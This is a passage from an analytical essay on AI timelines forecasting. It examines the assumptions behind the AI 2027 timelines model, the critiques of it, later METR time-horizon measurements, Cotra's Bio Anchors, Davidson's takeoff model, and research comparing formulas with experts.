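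Zhang and Schwarz think this is because people don't expect a program to choose its level of detail to tell them something. A computer will print as many digits as its makers allow. The program's figures also influenced the participants no more than a round price from a shop did, so the participants gave a number no extra weight for coming from a computer. However, an average of current prices is a simple fact, and people may react differently to a forecast.

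Two well-known papers on forecasts reached opposite conclusions. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who made forecasts in their work relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

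These results may be compatible, because Dietvorst and his colleagues measured what happens after people see an algorithm fail, while most of Logg and her colleagues' participants had seen no errors. Readers of *AI 2027* in April 2025 were more like Logg's participants, since no one could yet check the timelines model's main date. A general reader might therefore have given the 2027 date more weight as a simulation result than as an opinion. But a reader with her own view on AI would probably have given the simulation less weight, and any advantage from using one could disappear once a few of the predictions had failed.

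The algorithms in such experiments also differ from the timelines model. People usually hear that an algorithm has learned from data, so they have some reason to expect it to find patterns that a person would miss. The timelines model mostly combines its makers' estimates, so a reader who knows this should treat its date much as she would treat their opinion. If she gives the date more weight because it came out of a computer, most of that extra weight is unearned.

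### From short texts to a long scenario

The participants in these experiments had little time and little reason to care. In the four chart replications, they earned 12 to 20 cents, and half finished in about two minutes. Some later said they had treated the question as hypothetical and rated the drug from the numbers alone. Dragicevic and Jansen concede that the task may have been too artificial to capture real-world persuasion.

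Someone who reads all of *AI 2027* sees dozens of figures over an hour or more. Small effects might add up over that time, or they might fade as the reader becomes absorbed in the plot or notices weak points. The experiments don't show which happens, because each measured a single reaction to a single short text.

The experiments also changed one feature at a time and usually said little about the speaker. A scenario's numbers come with its authors' reputations, and Zhang and Schwarz's results suggest that precision matters only when people trust the speaker's knowledge. If so, a forecast that names a month will influence readers more if they know that Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster. Some of the authority that critics attribute to the numbers may therefore come from the reputations of the people who published them.

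Technical training seems to offer some protection against these effects. The equation did not impress Eriksson's scientists and mathematicians, expert negotiators distrusted excessive precision, and professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm. The main exception is a further experiment with 111 people, in which Tal reports that a chart had more effect on those who claimed a stronger scientific background. This finding deserves little weight, given what happened to his other chart results.

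But this protection may not extend to the timelines supplement. A trained reader could see that Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with food sharing or job applications. The supplement's equations make sense and relate to its subject. The doubtful parts are the choice of growth curve and guesses such as the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. A mathematician could find every calculation correct and therefore trust the date more than the guesses justify. Judging these inputs takes knowledge of AI research rather than mathematics, and even specialists disagree about them.

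The experiments are most relevant to people who never read the scenario. Someone who sees one chart on social media, or reads a paragraph reporting that a computer simulation points to 2027, is in nearly the same position as the people who read about the cold drug. She spends a minute or two on it, sees no range or explanation, and must judge the claim mostly by how it looks and who seems to be making it.

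## How much of the AI 2027 timelines forecast comes from its assumptions

The timelines supplement forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive in two ways. One method extends the growth in time horizons until they reach the length a superhuman coder would need. The other, which Lifland trusts more, starts from a benchmark and adds the time needed to learn what the benchmark leaves out. Both methods begin with METR's tests of AI systems but also depend on guesses about things METR had not tested.

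### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic gave most inputs an 80% range.

| Input | Central value and range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% time horizon | 15 minutes, no range | Measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment between several measured trends |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Guess |
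| Growth curve | Lifland: 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% slowing; Jurkovic: 50%, 40%, 10% | Guess |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Guess based on falling prices |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Guess |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once a superhuman coder exists | Lifland: 8.5 times normal (2.5 to 40); Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Guess |

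Each run of the simulation counts the doublings between 15 minutes and the required horizon, calculates how long they take on the chosen curve, and adds the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap. It then shortens the total, because better AIs should speed up research on the next ones, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones. All horizons are in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours.

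Lifland first guessed that a superhuman coder must handle real projects that take the best programmers about six months. He then multiplied this by 20 to get ten years, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were often new to the code. On METR's own software, newcomers had taken 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems. Comparing an AI with slow testers makes its horizon look longer, so he set a higher bar. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but he did not derive the factor of 20 from a measurement.

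### The superexponential curve

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take:

Total = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term on the right except the first and a new last one. That leaves 0.1 × Total = T − 0.9ⁿT, so:

Total = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

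0.9ⁿ is always above zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. If T is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. It leaves out the simulation's other steps, so it does not reproduce the published dates.

| Start and threshold | Doublings | Superexponential | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
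| 15 minutes to 10 working years (Lifland) | about 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 working months | about 46 | just under 45 months | 207 months |

Counted from April 2025, the dates in the first two rows range from September 2027 to May 2031. All of them are based on the same starting horizon and first doubling time, so the whole difference comes from the curve and the threshold.

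The superexponential curve also hides how unsure Lifland was about the threshold. The top of his range is 14,400 times the bottom, but the curve gets from one to the other in about 13 months, compared with 62 under steady doubling. The 10% also matters a great deal. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 51 months at 5%, 37 at 10%, and 28 at 15%. The April 2025 version used 10% in every superexponential run. In May, Lifland replaced it with a range, which moved the model's median by only about a month, probably because the higher and lower values roughly cancelled out.

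The forecast also depends on measured inputs. If METR had found that horizons doubled every two years, Lifland's threshold would have been about 16 years away on the superexponential curve and almost 33 years away with steady doubling. The faster trend METR found is therefore evidence for a date within a decade or so, provided that it continues and that time horizons measure the right skills, but it is much weaker evidence for 2027 rather than 2031.

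titotal thought the curve's behaviour was a reason to distrust it. A Reddit user had changed the simulation's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date still came out in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI that can barely do anything should not be about a year from replacing programmers.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that the Reddit user should have changed the doubling time as well. They think doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should take much longer to double it. If doubling times also shrank by the same proportion at each of the 36 earlier doublings, the first would take almost 17 years, and the AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the 45-month limit still applies to an AI that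 starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months for its next doubling, which was the starting point in April 2025.

### Reasons to expect superexponential growth

The team has withdrawn one of the several reasons the supplement originally gave for the curve. The supplement had argued that the trend was steeper than it looked because companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it was. If one model was released seven months after training and a later one after only one month, the companies finished them six months further apart than the release dates suggest.

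titotal also said that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, since it could be a temporary jump or the start of a faster steady trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that the data are weak evidence and that their original reasoning was underdeveloped. Even so, they now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, for two reasons that don't depend on the recent data.

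The first argument is that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR's researchers made the same argument in their original paper.

titotal doesn't accept that horizons should shoot to infinity, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The supplement itself had raised another difficulty. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so even an AI better than any person might drop below 80% success at some length. Lifland's reply is to imagine human programmers running 100 times faster. If a programmer succeeds on a task only 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. This assumes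 that the programmer can tell which attempt worked, which is often hard on a long project.

Second, Lifland argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends largely on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills apply to every part of a long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

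Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows when doublings start to get faster. Lifland's intuition, from his own coding projects, is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. Suppose doublings stay at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and only then each take 10% less time than the last. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold would take about 44 months, almost the same as with steady doubling, and reaching Lifland's would take about 60. Someone could therefore accept that superexponential growth is inevitable and still reject most of the time savings it produces in the model.

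Lifland's May 2025 update moved partway towards this, giving superexponential growth a 25% chance of applying from the start and a rising chance of beginning at longer horizons. titotal found the delayed version even harder to justify, because the recent speed-up no longer counts as evidence for it. The delayed version does lose that evidence, but the argument about long-task skills fits a late start better than an immediate one.

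### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The second method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. People who worked for eight hours scored a median of 0.66, and the best AI result at the time was about 0.6. The forecasters counted the benchmark as solved at 1.5, a score they thought the best human could reach in eight hours.

The supplement fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores and projected that scores would reach 1.5 in 2026. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which the forecasters set at about 2.0. They reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only half a year. titotal replied that they had tried only ceilings above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 scores would never reach 1.5. When he estimated the ceiling from the scores instead, the best fit implied that AI systems had almost reached their maximum already. He considered this absurd and used it to show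 that the ceiling can't be estimated from past scores until growth has clearly begun to slow.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defend the guess by noting that METR's estimates of the highest achievable score for each task averaged 1.67. But the simulation did not use the curve. Lifland entered an 80% range by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031. The team now basically agrees that the RE-Bench step was pointless and attributes it largely to time pressure.

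After RE-Bench, the model extends the time horizon again, from a guessed value of about 2.5 hours to a few working weeks. This takes 18 months in Lifland's central estimate and 16 in Jurkovic's. The forecasters had already shortened the doubling time to about three months to allow for superexponential growth, but they used the shorter figure in the exponential runs too. titotal objected, and the team accepts that it handled this step badly.

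The remaining gaps cover skills that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as handling a very large codebase, coordinating several projects or working without automatic feedback, as well as cost and speed, and anything the forecasters had missed. The central estimates for these six gaps total about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for the forecasters at FutureSearch. All of them could see the same benchmark results, so the difference of almost four years between the lowest and highest totals comes from judgment.

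The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for it, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. Lifland estimated a range for the effect of removing the automatic score, multiplied it by another guess for the distance to harder tasks, and cut the result by a third for progress already made by then. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to combine these estimates, and it gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

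Jurkovic started with a gap of 12 to 24 months and expected other improvements to have already closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. He also wanted to allow for a very small gap, so he entered a range of 0.5 to 18 months. The model uses the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, which gives 3 months. A reader who saw only that median would not know that his reasoning started with 12 to 24 months.

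FutureSearch argued partly from RE-Bench, where AIs checked the automatic score about ten times as often as human experts did. Without that score, the AIs' performance might drop more than the experts'. This is a useful observation, but it doesn't imply 18 months in particular. Lifland and Jurkovic note that no benchmark could yet test these later steps.

### AI speed-ups and the backcast

Both methods assume that AI systems will speed up AI research before a superhuman coder exists. With Lifland's central values, algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and rises to 8.5 times. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. Because of this speedup in algorithmic progress, even the curve labelled exponential grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The team added a note explaining the label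 after titotal complained about it.

titotal tested this part of the model with a backcast, running it backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It put the speed of algorithmic progress in 2022 at about 0.6, well below the speed with no AI help at all. By that measure, AI assistance had made progress much faster since 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The central superexponential curve also fitted METR's earlier data badly.

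Lifland and Kokotajlo traced both failures largely to a bug. They had meant the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the extra speed would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, and the total multiplier 1.87. The code instead applied exponential growth to the total multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives a halfway multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Fixing the bug would have delayed the time-horizon model's median by nine months.

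With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better, but the exponential one fits the earliest models worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run a backcast before publishing. They also warn against relying too much on the fit, because METR's series joins three sets of tasks and its earliest values are doubtful. These are fair reasons for caution, and they also limit how much the fit supports the corrected curve.

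The forecasters had no historical measurements of AI's effect on research speed, so they compared the corrected backcast with estimates by six people, including themselves and Jurkovic. This comparison can show that the model matches its makers' views of the past, but those views may be wrong.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has since estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

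The model's guesses can be compared with this, but only loosely. In the corrected formula with Lifland's central values, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast about 40% of the way to a superhuman coder, and 3 times as fast about 85% of the way. Even if the formula is right, METR's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic is nearer the middle or the end.

### Six curves through the same data

titotal also drew six curves that a forecaster could defend with the data available in 2025. Some of them required an argument for ignoring the older results. He endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely.

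| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's central superexponential case, with AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
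| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

He also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other was still at a few months. Pindyck's squared and cubed damage functions have the same problem.

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. But they disagreed with titotal, who wanted a simpler model because nine or more parameters are too many for 11 data points. They preferred to include every effect they thought important. However, the simulation left out the slower accelerating curve, so its spread of dates could not show how much the forecast depended on that omission.

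### What the December 2025 model takes from judgment

The model that replaced these two methods in December 2025 combines them by extending the time horizon and then allowing for one optional gap. It has no RE-Bench step. Its simulation begins in 2012, so anyone can compare its path with past progress. It also represents diminishing returns to research, which the first version handled poorly.

The growth curve is still a judgment. The new model measures each doubling of the time horizon in effective compute rather than months, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Each doubling needs 92% as much progress as the one before, a figure Lifland chose after comparing imagined coding projects. The time horizon still reaches infinity after a finite amount of progress, now 12.5 times the amount needed for the first doubling instead of 10 times. In December 2025 the team expected a long-run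 doubling time of 5.5 to 6 months. If effective compute grew steadily, the time horizon would then reach infinity in about six years, compared with 45 months in the original central case.

Lifland thinks even this version may be too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other equations but found none about as simple that matched his intuitions better. The modellers also have to judge what horizon an automated coder needs, how large any remaining gap is, and how AI skill at choosing experiments will grow.

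### The state of the time-horizon data

So far, the two curves have been too close together for measurements to show which is right, though later measurements could. In the worked example, the simplified curves for steady and superexponential growth both give an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes in late November 2025. For early February 2026, the steady curve gives 70 minutes and the superexponential curve gives 78. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file, gives 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 27 to 170 minutes, which includes both curves' values.

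The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was even less certain. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. If the doubling time stayed constant, that change alone would bring Lifland's ten-year threshold about a year and a half closer.

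In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours and Lifland's of 20,000 are both far higher, so METR could not have confirmed that an AI had reached either one.

METR published another update on 20 November 2026, co-authored by Jurkovic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

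If that week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is probably four to eight hours, since METR's 80% figures have been about a fifth to a tenth of its 50% figures. For November 2026, the simplified steady curve gives about 5 hours and the superexponential one about 11. The estimate is somewhat closer to the steady curve, but the conversion is too rough to rule out the superexponential one. It does count against titotal's two fastest curves, in which AI systems reached 1.5 working months by the middle of the year.

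Some of the new tasks also test skills for which the second method relied on guesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic check that a model can use to improve its answer, so the results suggest that the feedback gap is real, but they don't show how many months it will take to close.

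In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at work inside companies instead of benchmarks. He argues that the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. His evidence covers only a few months at one company, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. But Lifland multiplied his threshold by 20 because he expected real work to be harder than METR's tests, and Naam's comparison suggests that the difference between them may change. If it grows, even a correct forecast of METR's time horizon would give too early a date for the superhuman coder.

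## Whether other AI forecasting models add information beyond judgment

Much of the date in the *AI 2027* timelines model came from its makers' guesses, and every other model of when AGI will arrive depends on guesses too. A calculation can't contain more evidence than its inputs, but a forecaster can still learn something from it.

A model can show a forecaster that her beliefs don't fit together. Suppose that in 2020 she thought AGI would take a trillion times as much computing power as the largest training run so far, that the available computing power would grow tenfold a year, and that AGI would arrive in 2050. At that growth rate, a trillionfold increase takes 12 years, so enough computing power would be available in 2032. She must either change one of her beliefs or explain the other 18 years. To test whether a model helps in this way, she can write down her estimates of the inputs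 and the result before she runs it, then check whether her inputs produce the result she expected.

A model can also show a forecaster consequences of her assumptions that she hadn't seen. She can test for this by guessing how far the forecast date will move when she changes one input, then changing it. She can also try to make the model produce the date she already believed. If that takes only small changes to inputs she was never sure about, she has learned very little from the model.

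Finally, a model can make predictions that can be proved wrong before the main date. The test is to name a measurement, a date and a result that would count against the model, and to check whether the model predicts better than a simple rule such as continuing the trend.

### Biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was a 169-page report from 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts round the median to 2050.

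Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and how fast computation was becoming available. To answer the first question, she took a weighted average of estimates based on several comparisons to biology, the "anchors" of the title. One anchor was the computing power of a human brain. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. To answer the second question, she projected spending on AI, the price of computing and the progress of algorithms.

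In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the *AI 2027* drafts, reviewed Cotra's Bio Anchors report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He used John Crox's comparison of the forecast with later data from the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

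Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes about 22 years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the amount of computation that AGI needs moves the date by less than two years at either rate. The anchors differed from one another by far more than tenfold, but the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that the estimate barely changes if only the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours to days, is kept. The arguments about the worms therefore concerned a part of the report that hardly affected its median.

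Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In her main source, the computation needed to match an older image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used her judgment to assume a slower rate, partly because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. This adjustment put her estimate further from later data than the source's rate would have been.

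The report did well on consistency, since anyone who accepted its inputs had to accept roughly its date or find a missing step. It did less well at showing consequences, although its equations contained the important one. Cotra gave readers a version they could adjust, but she entered single values for key quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this made the model overconfident. If she had used ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown her where to spend her time.

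The report's best feature was that anyone could check its growth rates against data within five years. Its median date for AGI is still untested because AGI has not arrived. A later model built on Cotra's gives 2030 when run with Epoch's figures, and Alexander counts it in the approach's favour that this fits "the current vibes". That agreement is poor evidence that the model works, because a model is supposed to improve on current opinion.

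### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had rejected the whole method of forecasting AGI from the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as a dialogue. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they also use computation so differently that a count of the brain's operations is just as worthless for predicting AGI. In his view, the 20-watt argument sounds sillier only because people know more about how brains and chips use energy.

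In his account, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, which he thought was enough to match a brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI.

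Yudkowsky also argues that the median of such a forecast will be too late if it treats errors in both directions as equally likely, because researchers keep learning and will probably find more efficient methods than any a forecaster can describe today. He cites a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and suggests that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, helped Cotra's report arrive at that number.

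Cotra's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the report's purpose. It described one very expensive way to build transformative AI, and by the time a company could afford it, somebody would probably have used it or found a cheaper one. That makes the estimate a rough upper limit on the arrival date. The reply is also a fair answer to the 20-watt comparison, because nobody knows how to build AGI that runs on 20 watts, whereas training a huge network was at least a plausible method. But Cotra thought other obstacles might cause delays and treated her median as a rough central estimate rather than an upper limit, so Yudkowsky's point about one-sided errors still applies.

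The defenders also denied that the method automatically produces a forecast of 30 years. People who used the report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to 40 years. This weakens the joke about Platt's law, but if readers could reach any median in that range, the report did not constrain their forecasts much.

A 2026 forum essay, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, agrees with Yudkowsky about the averaging. Rough estimates often work well because their errors partly cancel. If five factors are each off by a factor of about two, their product is typically off by a factor of only four or five. But this fails if one of the factors has nothing to do with the question. The essay gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. Even if the two balanced, a prime minister would still doubt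 the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, as the essay admits, but it explains why a sensible-looking average doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound.

So far, Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error. Algorithms, one of the inputs he had mocked as adjustable, improved much faster than Cotra expected. But AI did improve largely through more computing power, at measurable rates, which supports Cotra's method. Yudkowsky had suspected that the gains from simply making GPT models bigger would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Companies have since gone well past that, though partly with training methods he wasn't considering.

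His essay is also hard to score because it contains few numbers. A commenter on the forum essay complains that a long report with graphs still impresses people more than a dialogue, even when the dialogue was closer to the truth, and insists that "169 pages counts for nothing good". The commenter is right that the report's length is not evidence for its date, but critics could find the weak input because Cotra had written down where it came from and how little time she had spent on it.

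### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Cotra's model assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of what AI systems can do. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a successor, also made for Open Philanthropy, in which AI systems take over part of AI research before they can do everything, so progress speeds up as AGI approaches. The model's central guess is the size of the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, which Davidson puts at a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. Crossing that gap would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

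This model did show consequences that would be hard to see without it. Davidson cautiously guessed that AI able to do a fifth of research tasks would make AI research about 1.3 times as fast. In his full simulation, automation cut the time AI took to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5, because each gain in speed helps produce the next. He also found it hard to get a transition longer than ten years unless training AGI with 2020 methods would have taken at least 10³⁸ operations, a hundred times his median estimate. Someone who expects AGI soon but also expects a slow transition would have to reconcile the two. Both results still depend on Davidson's equations, which a critic could reject.

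Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that in January 2023 Davidson was only speculating that impressive AI would persuade investors to spend far more on it. They soon did, but Davidson had put this guess into the model himself, so the credit belongs to his judgment.

The date usually cited from the model, about 2040, comes from Davidson's preferred settings. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045 from a Monte Carlo simulation. A 2025 post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, used newer figures and reported how much each change moved the date of full automation.

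| Inputs | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's settings | about 2040 |
| Measured growth in computing power and algorithms | late 2034 |
| New estimate of what 2024 AI systems could automate | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Only the growth figures come from measured trends. The other change starts from an estimate that 2024 AI systems could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which the post describes as hard to ground in data. That estimate cuts the computation AGI needs about 5,000-fold and accounts for the last six years of the shift. The post's headline date of 2030 is the mean of a range from 2026 in its aggressive scenario to 2035 in its conservative one.

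According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model with median settings gives 2034, a date nobody can check yet. GATE estimates the computation needed for AGI the same way Cotra and Davidson do, and like Davidson's model, it lets automation speed up research. If the three models had agreed, they would not have provided three independent pieces of evidence, because a mistake in their shared method would affect them all.

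### Models that changed their makers' minds

The AI Futures Project reports a clear case of modelling changing forecasters' opinions, rather than just supporting what they already believed. Its December 2025 model put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, and the team says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

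The team broke down a five-year difference under Lifland's settings. About two years came from assuming that AI systems speed up research less before they can do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. The last year came from new parameter estimates, and only 0.6 years of that reflected time horizons growing more slowly than predicted under the old settings.

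Part of the largest change came from an assumption that the team hadn't noticed it was making. In the old model, a lasting twofold boost to research would permanently double the rate of progress, as if new ideas never became harder to find. Building a better model did help the team see this unexpected consequence, but the second model was partly correcting an error that the first had introduced.

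Kokotajlo's intuition was that full automation of coding was no more than five years away. He wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He didn't trust the model very much, but he thought no other single method deserved more trust. He kept its median and widened the range on both sides, with a 9% chance of things going crazy by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI in 2050. Lifland, by contrast, thought by December that the later median he had chosen by judgment in April 2025 looked more accurate than his old model's.

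These cases show that forecasters sometimes follow a model against their own instincts. They can't show that the forecasts improved, because each forecast was compared with another forecast rather than with what happened.

### Research on formulas and experts

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. It cites forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds that it will do so by 2028. Both forecasts look much better now than when they were made, but neither date has arrived, and people are more likely to remember old forecasts that now look good. In 1999, Hans Moravec moved his own date from 2010 to 2040.

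Psychologists have firmer evidence from other fields. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as how patients or students would do. In nearly every study, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even crude formulas that give every factor the same weight often beat experts. He thought experts were good at knowing which factors matter but bad at combining them consistently.

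Extrapolating AI trends is more like the task in Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, whose first results appeared in 1982. Entrants forecast many data series, such as sales and economic indicators, and the organisers compare the forecasts with values they withheld. Complicated methods have often failed to beat simple ones, and averaging the forecasts of several methods has tended to do well.

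All this research depends on having many cases with known outcomes. Meehl could compare formulas with clinicians because many patients had already recovered or relapsed, and Makridakis has thousands of completed series. AGI has not yet arrived, so nobody can learn from past cases which growth curve or threshold predicts it. Timelines models also rely on guesses about inputs such as the time horizon an automated coder needs, whereas a formula for student admissions uses recorded grades.

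Dawes's explanation still partly applies. A forecaster who combines a dozen considerations in her head may weigh them differently on Monday and Friday, and using a model would keep the weights the same. But if all her guesses err in the same direction, as Cotra's mostly did, the model's forecast would err in that direction too.

The competitions are more informative about short forecasts of benchmarks, where data accumulate quickly. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already. METR's time-horizon series begins with models from 2019, so in late 2025 the rule supported extending it into the early 2030s. The project's simulations sometimes run into the 2050s and beyond, and the team accepts that the simulations become less reliable the further they go.

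### Forecasts that have resolved

The track record of expert panels and forecasting platforms on AI comes mostly from questions about benchmarks a year or so ahead. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best AI system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but the best score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

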